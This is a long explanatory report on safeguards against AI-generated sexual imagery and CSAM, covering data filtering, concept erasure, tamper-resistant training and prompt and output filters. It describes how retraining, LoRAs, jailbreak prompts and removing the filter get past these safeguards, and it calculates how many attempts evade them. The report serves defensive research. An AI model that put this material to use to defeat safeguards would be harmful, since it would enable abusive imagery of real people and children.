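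Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. The difficulty, $Q_\alpha$, is the smallest number of attempts that brings this chance up to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$Q_\alpha = \min\{\,n : 1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha\,\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, if half of all attempts succeed, four attempts give a 93.75 percent chance of at least one success and five give 96.9 percent, so $Q_\alpha = 5$. Even if a filter cuts the success rate tenfold, to $r = 0.05$, $Q_\alpha$ rises only to 59. If an image takes five seconds, the attacker waits about five minutes instead of 25 seconds.

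The full condition for security also counts the time spent altering the model:

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time it takes to alter the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one image, and $t_{\max}$ the delay the developer considers long enough. Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as an example of $t_{\max}$. At five seconds an image, and with no retraining, a filter would have to reduce the attacker's success rate to about one in 42 million. With an open-weight model the attacker can retrain instead, so they argue that developers should focus on increasing $t_1$ until undoing the filter takes about as long as training a model from scratch. It currently takes less than an hour.

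### Finding the children

A filter can remove only the images it detects. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of detecting children on about 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a fairly tidy collection of captioned web images, and about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a messier one. In CC3M, the best caption-based method found 59 percent of the children, and the best image-based method found 88 percent. Combining the two raised this to 93.9 percent, the highest detection rate among the methods they compared in full.

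That method also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children, and these made up about two in three of the pictures it removed. If 7 percent of the images in a two-billion-image dataset show children, the same share as in CC3M, a filter with the same accuracy would still miss about 8.5 million of those images. Checking the whole dataset one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Developers can split some of that work across many machines, but doing so costs money.

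### What the filtered models could still do

The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and one on the filtered data, keeping everything else the same. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks and can make it harder to tell whether that person is a child. The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the images.

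| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of child images the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed after filtering ($\alpha = 0.95$) | 12 | 9 |
| The same, with an automated search for better prompts | 9 | 7 |

Removing 94 percent of the children from the training data reduced the success rate and made raters clearly less confident that they were looking at a child, but it fell far short of removing the model's ability to draw children. The 12 attempts needed correspond to a success rate of 22 to 24 percent per image.

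This fits Kale and colleagues' results with hair colour and eyeglasses. In one of their tests, the combination appeared quite abruptly once there were enough examples, which they take as a sign that partial filtering could work if it got below the threshold. In CC3M, children made up only about 0.6 percent of the pictures left after filtering, but that was still too many. Neither group established whether the threshold is a number of pictures or a share of the dataset. If it is a number, filtering is less likely to work for large commercial datasets, because the same filter would leave far more pictures of children in them.

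The filter also made the children in the images look older, about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight without filtering. That might deter some offenders, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Fine-tuning removed most of what protection filtering had provided. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the CC3M model needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The children in the filtered models' images still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' images.

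They also fitted models to the faces of three child actors who had become famous after the training data was collected. The filter made no measurable difference to whether the image showed a child in glasses or whether the raters recognised the actor. There were only five raters, all from the research team, because the team didn't want to show strangers images of identifiable children. Still, this test is the closest to the situation of a student whose classmate has her photographs, and it gives no sign that filtering children out of the data would help her.

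### Would a perfect filter be enough?

These results might only show that the detector wasn't good enough. To find out, Creţu and colleagues needed something that a model had not learned from its training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, three months after the model they tested, Stable Diffusion 1.4. No prompt they tried produced it. They then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, and 87 out of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. Because "gatito" is Spanish for kitten, the name might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with its letters scrambled and eventually reached 85 out of 100.

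A perfect filter worked against people who used only prompts, but someone with the weights could undo it with further training. This example was easy because the model had already learned what cats and cartoons look like. Restoring a whole category such as nudity might take more pictures and more training. But offenders have plenty of both kinds of picture to train on, and adult sexual images are legal to collect.

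The stand-in also limits the rest of the study. The models were small by commercial standards, and their images mostly showed clothed people with visible faces. A child in glasses is an everyday sight, and a sexual scene might be much harder for a model to put together from its parts, in which case 12 attempts would be too low an estimate. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check this. They expect larger models to make the combination easier, which would reduce the number of attempts needed.

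### What filtering does to ordinary pictures

Filtering out photographs of children also removes whatever else appears in them. A standard measure of overall image quality barely changed after filtering, which would reassure a developer who checked only that measure. Creţu and colleagues then prompted the models for three ordinary subjects, "woman", "mother" and "playground".

The filtered LAION-Face model was poor at generating playgrounds. Every picture in that collection contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children, so filtering out children left few playgrounds. The CC3M model, trained on many pictures without people, did much better. Mothers looked older in both models' images, by about 12 years in one and 9 in the other, presumably because young mothers are more often photographed with their children. The LAION-Face model also produced paintings of women and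 mothers more often.

A more cautious filter, with fewer false alarms, fixed two of these problems on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M. Training on bigger datasets should make it easier for models to draw playgrounds again. It won't necessarily correct the age of the mothers they draw, because a filter that removes images of some kinds of mothers more often than others will skew a dataset of any size.

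### Why both studies can be right

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that filtering training data "substantially increases barriers to misuse", while Creţu and colleagues conclude that it gives open-weight models no protection. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because they studied different filters. Kamachee and colleagues studied Stability AI's filter, which removed sexual content but kept images of children, whereas Creţu and colleagues removed images of children but kept sexual content.

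The larger difference is that Civitai's counts reflect the choices of thousands of people, while Creţu and colleagues assume a person who wants this particular model to work and will spend an hour retraining it. Most people on Civitai want results quickly and will take the easiest model available, so an hour of retraining and the trouble of finding suitable pictures can be reason enough to use something else. The 186 sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 2 are consistent with both accounts, because they show that people could retrain the filtered model but very few did.

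Someone who retrains an open-weight model to get around the filtering can also upload the result, which spares everyone else the work. Hosted services don't have this weakness. Their operators can refuse further requests and close an account after a dozen suspicious attempts, so filtering is useful there even if it makes harmful images only modestly harder to produce. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone and leave open how much it adds to other safeguards.

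The effect of filtering therefore depends largely on what else people can download. Stable Diffusion 1 was unfiltered and just as easy to get as version 2. If version 2 had been the only good open model, the people who went back to version 1 would have had a reason to retrain version 2 instead, and the counts might look very different.

### The case of Wan 2.1

Something similar may have happened with video. Alibaba released Wan 2.1, an open-weight video generator, in 2025. According to its technical report, the company scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered it accordingly. Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless found that, among ten popular open video models, the Wan 2.x family, which includes later versions, accounted for 62 percent of the sexual variants on Civitai and an archive of that site, compared with 41 percent of the ordinary ones. In searches of Reddit forums,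 the shares were 40 percent and 16 percent.

Wan accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91 percent of the rest, so its lead among the sexual videos mostly reflects how widely people used it for videos of all kinds. Even so, the pattern is the reverse of that for Stable Diffusion 2, which had few sexual variants even for an unpopular model.

Alibaba's filter may have been too loose from the start, or people may have undone a good filter by modifying the model, because no rival was worth switching to. Counts of variants and videos can't distinguish these explanations, because they include the effects of changes people made after downloading the model. Testing whether the original weights can produce adult content would help, as would knowing what threshold Alibaba used and how much material it removed. The technical report gives neither figure, and Alibaba did not reply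 when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details.

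## Can a harmful ability be removed after training, and does it stay removed?

Developers have to filter data before training, so applying a filter later means training the model again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of processor time. A developer who finds out after training that a model can make sexual images can instead edit the finished weights, which takes less computation. The paper's own editing method takes 1,000 small training steps and needs no images.

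### Concept erasure, step by step

Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Gandikota and colleagues' version starts with two copies of the model. One keeps its original weights $\theta^*$ throughout, and the other has weights $\theta$ that the training will change. The developer describes the unwanted concept $c$ in a word or two, such as "nudity". Each training step then goes as follows:

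1. The copy being edited starts to make an image of $c$ and stops partway, which leaves a partly noisy latent $z_t$.
2. The original copy predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with $c$ as the prompt and once with an empty caption. The difference between the two predictions is the shift that the concept causes.
3. The software takes the unprompted prediction and subtracts $\eta$ times that shift.
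4. It adjusts $\theta$ so that the edited copy, when given $c$, comes closer to predicting the result.

The target in step 3 is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

and the training minimises $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$. If the original model predicts 0.2 at some point in the latent without a prompt and 0.5 with the word "nudity", the shift is 0.3, and with $\eta=1$ the target is −0.1.

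This is the guidance formula with $w=-\eta$. Ordinary guidance pushes an image towards the prompt as the program draws it. Erasure instead trains a push in the opposite direction into the weights, so the user has no separate program to delete.

In terms of probabilities, the method aims for a model that makes an image $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

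where $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is how strongly the original model associates the image with the concept. Take two images that the original model was equally likely to make, one with an association of 90 percent and the other with 1 percent. With $\eta=1$, the first should become 90 times rarer than the second, and with $\eta=3$, about 729,000 times rarer. Real models fall well short of this ideal.

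The developer also has to choose which weights to edit. Cross-attention layers carry the prompt into the image, so editing only those layers mostly breaks the link between a word and what it depicts. Gandikota and colleagues recommend this for removing a named artist's style. For nudity they edit the other layers, because a model can produce nude images from prompts that never mention nudity. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which extends concept erasure to flow-matching models, still uses their method as a baseline and describes the same two settings.

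### How much it removes, and what else it damages

Gandikota and colleagues generated images from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content and ran a nudity detector on the results. The detector flagged 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, and 134 from a version of 1.4 edited to erase nudity. On this test, a short edit to the old model reduced nudity more than retraining on filtered data, although neither brought the count close to zero.

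A larger $\eta$ erases more but damages the rest of the model. The last column of the table shows how much less often an image classifier recognised ordinary objects in the model's pictures.

| $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 83 to 92 percent costs a good deal, and it still leaves about one nude image in 12.

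Erasing whole objects caused similar damage. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one kind of object erased. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 percent of pictures, down from 78.2 percent, but recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. The model edited to erase churches mostly still drew the buildings, but without crosses. *CRCE* (2025) attributes such problems to the method's narrow target, because the method steers the model away from one concept without accounting for which related concepts should be erased or kept.

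### Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning teaches the model to answer an unwanted request with a harmless image, whereas erasure pushes the model away from the unwanted content without specifying a replacement. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023) pairs the unwanted concept with a harmless "anchor" and trains the model until the images it makes for the first match those for the second. In the notation above, the target becomes roughly the original model's prediction for the anchor, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_{\text{anchor}})$. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training a model to treat "a nude man" as "a man".

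The developer has to think of the requests in advance, and Li and colleagues note that the training is not guaranteed to carry over to requests worded differently. But unlike safeguards that protect individual people, both methods act on the sexual part of the image, whoever is in it, so they can protect a student whose photographs were never in the training data. To protect her when someone uploads her school portrait, the developer has to train the model to refuse harmful edits of photographs as well as harmful text prompts.

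### The FLUX.2 tests

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX family of open-weight models, trained its FLUX.2 models against both. According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the training data, then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress what remained. It hired a contractor, Cinder, to test five open-weight models before release, along with earlier checkpoints (versions saved during development) and rival open models.

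Cinder used about 3,800 prompts. Some asked for abusive images directly. Others disguised the request, combined individually innocent features, or asked the model to alter an uploaded photograph. Human labelers judged the results. An image generally counted as potential non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only if it showed an identifiable person undressed.

Black Forest Labs reports that the fine-tuning cut violations by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints, and that the released models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The smallest models, which people are most likely to run at home, did best.

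The first figure is better evidence about fine-tuning because it compares versions of the same models. The comparison with rivals also reflects training data and everything else the companies did differently. The company published the results itself and gave each model's violation rate only relative to the worst model tested, so readers can't tell how often an attempt succeeds.

That missing number matters a lot to someone generating images at home. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of prompts had worked on an earlier checkpoint. A 77 percent reduction would leave 9.2 percent, and a person trying such prompts at random would need 32 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. A 98 percent reduction would leave 0.8 percent, and the same person would need 373 attempts. Needing 373 attempts might put off a bored teenager, but needing 32 probably wouldn't.

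Cinder tested the models as released, and Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how they behave after fine-tuning or with a LoRA. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models, but gives no measurements to support this. It still discloses more than most developers. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open video models and found that none mentioned testing under harmful fine-tuning. Only the Cosmos report discussed any safeguard added after training.

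### Why erased abilities come back

Erasure holds up better than a separate filter, which a user can delete. Gandikota and colleagues were making that comparison in 2023 when they wrote that users could not get around erasure even if they had the weights. However, later researchers have repeatedly found that a modest amount of further training restores much of what erasure removed.

Retraining can restore an erased ability quickly because erasure trains the model's final output, and a network can change its output while keeping most of the knowledge behind it. An image generator passes its input through many layers, each of which computes an intermediate description of the picture. If the early layers still represent bodies in detail and only the later ones have learned to avoid producing them, someone retraining the model just has to correct the later layers. That is much quicker than teaching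 the whole network what a body looks like.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, express this with a standard result from information theory. Let $x$ be a harmful input, $h$ the model's intermediate description of it and $y$ the output. If $I$ measures how much one reveals about another, then

$$I(x;h) \ge I(x;y)$$

The output $y$ can't contain more information about the input $x$ than the layers $h$ that produced it, which means $I(x;y) \le I(x;h)$. But this inequality puts no upper limit on $I(x;h)$, so a developer can reduce $I(x;y)$ to zero while $I(x;h)$ stays as high as before.

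In tests on real models, further fine-tuning has restored some removed abilities but not others. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) applied Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and scored the model's ability to produce unsafe content at 0.155. After fine-tuning, the score was 0.780. A different erasure method reduced the score for generating celebrities to 0.002, and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.004. That method barely worked on unsafe content, which scored 0.652 after erasure and 0.715 after fine-tuning.

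A model that produces less nudity at release does not necessarily take longer to relearn it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports that adding noise to the erasure process cut a nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but a measure of how long the model took to relearn the content also fell slightly, from 538 to 524. So the FLUX.2 results, however good, can't replace a retraining test.

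### Training against the retrainer

Tamper resistance is how much retraining a safeguard inside the weights withstands before it stops working. To improve it, developers can make the retrained model part of the training objective. In simplified form, Li and colleagues' objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[S_{\text{harm}}(\phi(\theta))\big] - \lambda\,S_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Here $\phi$ is one way of retraining the model, $S_{\text{harm}}$ measures how well the retrained model makes harmful images, and $S_{\text{safe}}$ measures how well the released model handles ordinary requests. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much quality on ordinary requests matters. The possible values of $\phi$ include leaving the model unchanged, so the objective also covers people who only write prompts.

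Patronus, a system by Li and colleagues, simulates some of the ways a model could be retrained, since averaging over all of them is impossible. It retrains a copy of the model on sexual images for 20 steps and checks how well the copy now makes such images. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack should do worse. It repeats this with different kinds of retraining, and keeps training the original on ordinary pictures so that the model can still make them.

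Patronus protects two parts of the generator. It trains the denoising network to predict zero noise in unsafe images, so denoising them removes nothing. It also trains the decoder to return a blank picture when the latent is unsafe. The decoder works like an output filter, but a user who deletes it can't see any pictures.

Abdalla and colleagues' method, GIFT, goes after the intermediate descriptions directly. It alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, the whole denoising network trains on safe pictures with the usual objective. In the other, the cross-attention layers train on harmful pictures to minimise

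$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_j \lVert h_j - n_j\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training error with its sign reversed, so the model gets worse at denoising harmful images. In the second term, $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$ for a harmful image, and $n_j$ is random noise with the same mean and variance. This term pushes $h_j$ towards noise, which is meant to destroy the information that ordinary erasure leaves behind, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push.

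The alternation is meant to keep the two goals from undoing each other. The harmful-image step starts from weights that the safe-image step has just changed, so its update reflects that change. This wouldn't happen if the developer added the two objectives together. An earlier method, IMMA, prevented relearning effectively but also left the model bad at learning harmless things. GIFT resists relearning less than IMMA does, but hobbyists could still adapt the model.

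A third idea is a model that works normally as released but degrades when someone retrains it for a forbidden purpose, ideally until it is useless. Kale and colleagues trace these "self-destructing" models to work on classifiers by Peter Henderson and others, and mention *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) as a similar approach for image generators.

### How long the defences held

| Defence | Model | Retraining in the test | Result |
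|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary erasure, tested by Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 200 sexual images with captions | Failed after about 2 iterations |
| *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Up to 300 steps on harmful images | Unsafe score rose from 3 to 44; the original model scored 71 |
| Abdalla and colleagues (GIFT) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Part of a set of 40 sexual images, up to 2,500 steps | Still gave noisy or failed images |
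| Li and colleagues (Patronus) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Up to 2,000 images and 500 iterations | Held, then began to fail with more |

The self-destructing model mostly delayed the return of the harmful ability. After 50 steps of harmful fine-tuning, its unsafe score was 8, compared with 39 for ordinary unlearning, but after 300 steps its score had risen to 44, compared with 58 for ordinary unlearning.

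Kamachee and colleagues describe GIFT as resisting up to 2,500 steps of retraining. Abdalla and colleagues did not test beyond that point, so the defence may last longer, but they also retrained the model on very few pictures. A person with thousands of images would be a harder test. In their experiment with Van Gogh's style, ordinary erasure had failed by step 100, whereas GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. After that, the model produced near copies of its new training pictures without learning to paint a new subject in the style. This failure is fairly mild, since the person retraining the model already has those pictures.

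When Abdalla and colleagues trained the defended model for another 1,000 steps on a harmless landscape prompt, it became better at generating ordinary images and more resistant to relearning sexual ones. It is unclear why, and they leave the question for future work.

Patronus had the most thorough tests. Before any retraining, four people judged that prompts written to elicit sexual images succeeded 40 percent of the time on the original model, 9 percent after ordinary erasure and 3 percent with Patronus, while the quality of ordinary images barely changed. The researchers also attacked the denoising network and the decoder separately, each time assuming that the other had already lost its protection. They estimate that defeating Patronus takes at least 10 times as much data and 25 times as much computation as defeating earlier defences. But the earlier defences took so little computation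 to defeat that someone with a good home computer may still be able to defeat Patronus.

All these methods are meant to increase Creţu and colleagues' $t_1$, the time it takes to alter the model. Li and colleagues concede that a determined person could always discard the protected weights and train from scratch. The results in the table involve far less training than that. The papers report training in steps or iterations, which may process different numbers of pictures, so 2,500 in one paper isn't necessarily five times as much work as 500 in another.

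All four tests used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Protecting those models now would achieve almost nothing, because anyone can still get them without the defence. A developer would have to build the defence into a new model before release, and it would have to work on much larger networks. Kale and colleagues consider methods for blocking harmful LoRAs, as opposed to full fine-tuning, to be lacking. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since Abdalla and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested LoRAs and report that their defences held, but two tests on small, old models are too little evidence to be sure.

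### Models already in circulation

Most people who use a modified model didn't modify it themselves, so it also matters what happens to safeguards when others retrain and share models. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards).

Han and colleagues first found that the usual way of scoring such tests exaggerates the danger. Researchers often count a success whenever an automatic detector flags an image, but some flagged images no longer show what the prompt asked for, and others are too garbled to look real. Han and colleagues instead count only unsafe images that match the prompt and look plausible. The same problem could affect Gandikota and colleagues' nudity counts, which relied on a detector. It is also a reason to prefer human labelers,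 which the FLUX.2 tests used.

By the stricter measure, many of the modified models kept a fair amount of safety even without safeguards added afterwards, more than the laboratory results suggest. One possible reason is that the experimenters were trying to restore the harmful ability, while most hobbyists want something else, such as a watercolour style or more attractive spaceships. Some models may also have become too specialised to produce convincing photographs of other subjects.

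Han and colleagues also found a group of high-risk models. Some openly advertised sexual content, but others looked harmless until tested, so a hosting platform that relied on titles and descriptions would miss them. The researchers reported the high-risk models to Hugging Face. Their survey measured responses to prompts, so it doesn't show how much retraining the safer models would withstand. It also covers unsafe images in general, not specifically fakes of real people.

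The problem may be worse in newer models. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) compared eight open models and found that safety risks increased as image quality improved. The average risk across all image generators on Hugging Face could therefore seem low while the few models that people most want to use are the riskiest.

### Training a defence without the material

GIFT and Patronus both train a model on harmful images so that it resists producing them. This is unpleasant but lawful for adult sexual content, and Patronus draws on a collection of about 50,000 pornographic images. Nearly every developer would commit a crime by doing the same with CSAM, because they can't legally possess even one image. They therefore can't assemble the representative set of unsafe images that GIFT needs, a requirement Abdalla and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

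Concept erasure needs only a text description of the unwanted concept, not images of it. But in the first step of Gandikota and colleagues' method, the model starts to generate that concept, so a developer who tried to erase CSAM this way would produce partly formed images of it. The law might treat those images as CSAM, and few companies would want to take that risk.

A developer can instead make the model resist learning any adult sexual content. Like filtering out sexual content, this would also help protect adults from fake nudes. But it would block lawful adult uses, and nobody outside law enforcement could directly check whether the resistance withstands retraining on CSAM itself.

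A narrower defence would let people teach a model about children or about adult sexual content, but not both. Kale and colleagues describe this as largely unexplored. The defence would also have to work when the two subjects are taught separately, perhaps months apart or with two LoRAs made by different people, because neither step breaks the rule alone.

Kale and colleagues ask researchers to develop methods that need no harmful material, and ask developers to work with the organisations that can lawfully hold it. Hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF can train software on CSAM but are not allowed to generate any, so they could help build a defence but could not fully test it. Law enforcement agencies are allowed to do both, but Kale and colleagues warn that these agencies may lack the money or the technical expertise.

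## What do prompt and output filters catch, and who can switch them off?

Prompt and output filters are programs separate from the image generator. A prompt filter checks the request before the model generates an image, and an output filter checks the finished image. Unlike training-data filtering and concept erasure, these filters don't change what the model's weights can do. An operator can update them at any time without retraining the generator, but they have no effect unless someone runs them.

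### One request to ChatGPT

Suppose someone uploads a classmate's photograph to ChatGPT and asks for a sexual version of it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the request has to get past several checks:

1. A text classifier reads the request before it reaches the image model. If the request breaks OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT refuses it.
2. A second program, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the photograph and the text. OpenAI trained it to apply content rules to pictures as well as words.
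3. The image model draws the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model checks the result before the user sees it, and blocks it if it breaks the rules.

OpenAI also monitors use afterwards. It mentions suspending accounts only in a passage about biological misuse, but it suspended suspicious DALL-E 2 accounts in 2022, so it presumably also suspends accounts for sexual abuse. If the classmate is under 18, US law also requires a platform that becomes aware of CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. NCMEC makes the reports available to the police.

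To test the checks, OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules and recorded what each check would have caught. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
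| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

OpenAI reports that more than 99 percent of attempts ended safely in both modes, but that figure includes images that never broke a rule. Without filters, it would have been 78 percent in instant mode and 93 percent in thinking mode. Thinking mode does better because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures.

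Using both checks helped a good deal. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 harmful images, and the prompt check caught 60 of them, or 69 percent. The prompt check caught 77 percent overall, so an image that got past one check was only somewhat more likely than usual to get past the other. In thinking mode, the prompt check's two rates were even closer, at 46 and 48 percent.

In either mode, a little under 0.9 percent of attempts produced a harmful image that neither check caught. Someone picking such prompts at random would need about 350 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, by Creţu and colleagues' measure of difficulty. That would take half an hour at five seconds an image, which wouldn't deter a determined person. But in instant mode, the account would by then have more than 70 blocked images on record, giving OpenAI good reason to close it.

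These numbers cover all of OpenAI's rules, including those on violence, and the company gives no separate figure for sexual images of real people. The grader may also make some of the same mistakes as the filters, and a harmful image that both passed would not count as a miss. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless images its checks blocked.

### How Stable Diffusion's checker works

The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion is much simpler. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and images with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.

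*DiffGuard* (2024) describes the next steps. The checker compares the image's vector $v$ with 17 stored vectors $c_k$, each representing a banned concept. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold $\tau_k$, and the checker blacks out the image if, for any of the 17,

$$\frac{v\cdot c_k}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_k\rVert} > \tau_k$$

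For example, if an image scored 0.32 against a concept with a threshold of 0.30, the user would get a black square, regardless of the other 16 scores.

The developers published the 17 vectors without saying which concepts they stand for. *Add safety module functionality to readme* (natolambert), a proposed addition to the model's documentation, says this was done to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The omission also makes the filter's mistakes hard to explain. Boykis (2022), a blogger who worked through the code, had a picture of dolphins blocked and couldn't easily tell why. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) rejected the filter as a measure of unsafe images because it raised too many false alarms, but considered it good enough for warning users.

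Prompt filters can use the same kind of comparison. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) turns a prompt into a CLIP vector $h$ and passes it through a small extra network $g$ trained to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. It then compares the result, $z = g(h)$, with sets of harmful and harmless concepts instead of one banned concept at a time. A request for a medical diagram might resemble one banned concept but be much closer to the harmless set overall, so this method should raise fewer false alarms.

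Stable Diffusion's checker was mainly meant to keep users from seeing unwelcome nudity. The *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the early versions, lists "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it" as a misuse. It separately lists impersonating people without their consent, but the checker's comparison does not test for that. Qiwei (2026) wants AI safety researchers to change this emphasis and plan for harm to the person depicted.

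### Why most blocked images can be harmless

Suppose a service generates a million images, 1 percent of which break the rules, and its filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The filter would stop 9,500 harmful images and miss 500. It would also block 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless images, so about two in three of the images it blocks would be harmless.

In general, if a share $p$ of images break the rules, and the filter catches a share $r$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of blocked images that really were harmful is

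$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

Here, 32 percent of the images the filter flags actually break the rules. If only one image in a thousand broke the rules, that share would be less than 5 percent. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the filter would miss more harmful images.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) ran into this problem in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study of images that Grok generated publicly on X in February and March 2026. They used an open AI model to search about 50,000 conversations for sexualised images of real people made on request. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. The other 42 percent were false positives, even though the model had wrongly flagged only about 2.3 percent of the harmless conversations, close to the rate in the illustration.

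False alarms also limit when an operator can reasonably suspend accounts. With the illustrative filter, someone who makes 100 harmless pictures has an 87 percent chance of at least one wrong flag, so suspending people after a single flag would remove most of the regular customers. Repeated flags are much better evidence, because 100 harmless pictures would produce about two flags and 100 abusive ones about 95.

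Human review allows quicker action. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of them. If X had closed each account after its first confirmed case, it would have prevented the other 687 cases, 45 percent of the total, assuming nobody came back under a new name. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of each user's requests.

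### What an image doesn't show

A classifier can become very good at recognising nudity, but it cannot reliably identify which nude images are abusive, because that often depends on facts that are not in the picture.

A generated picture is NCII only if the person in it is real. Mai and colleagues found no agreed standard for how closely a generated figure must resemble someone to make that person identifiable. They describe a study that compared faces from six synthetic datasets with real faces in the training data. Software found matches in every dataset, but some of the matched pictures had no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed about others. Fontana and colleagues' reviewers also had trouble telling whether some images showed a real person, even though they could read the conversation.

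A list of famous faces protects only famous people. In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of AI nudification on the message board 4chan, 56 percent of the targets were not celebrities. An uploaded photograph gives a hosted service a better clue, because the person in it is probably real. An output filter that checks only the finished picture misses that clue. Many of the Grok requests looked harmless without the photograph or the earlier messages, so Fontana and colleagues want safeguards to check the whole conversation.

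You can't tell from a nude image alone whether the woman in it consented, because she and a stranger could make identical files. Fontana and colleagues tried to judge consent from the wording of the requests. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to someone else. This makes it likely that most of the images were non-consensual, but the researchers couldn't establish it for any single image, because a user may lie about being the person pictured or may have that person's permission.

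An operator could record permission separately, but that record can also be misleading. In 2026 Meta introduced a feature that let users generate images of anyone with a public Instagram profile unless that person had opted out. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that Meta never asked people for permission. Even a filter that applied this setting correctly would have allowed images of people who hadn't noticed it.

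A classifier can judge only how old a person in an image looks. A picture of a 17-year-old may look exactly like one taken a year later, and an invented person has no real age. Generated bodies may also be a poor guide, since the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* suggests that some generators have trouble depicting early puberty convincingly. An operator that allows adult content can leave a margin by blocking sexual images of anyone who might be under, say, 25, though this also blocks many images of adults. Testing the classifier is harder because, according to Kale and colleagues, there is no public benchmark for detecting CSAM.

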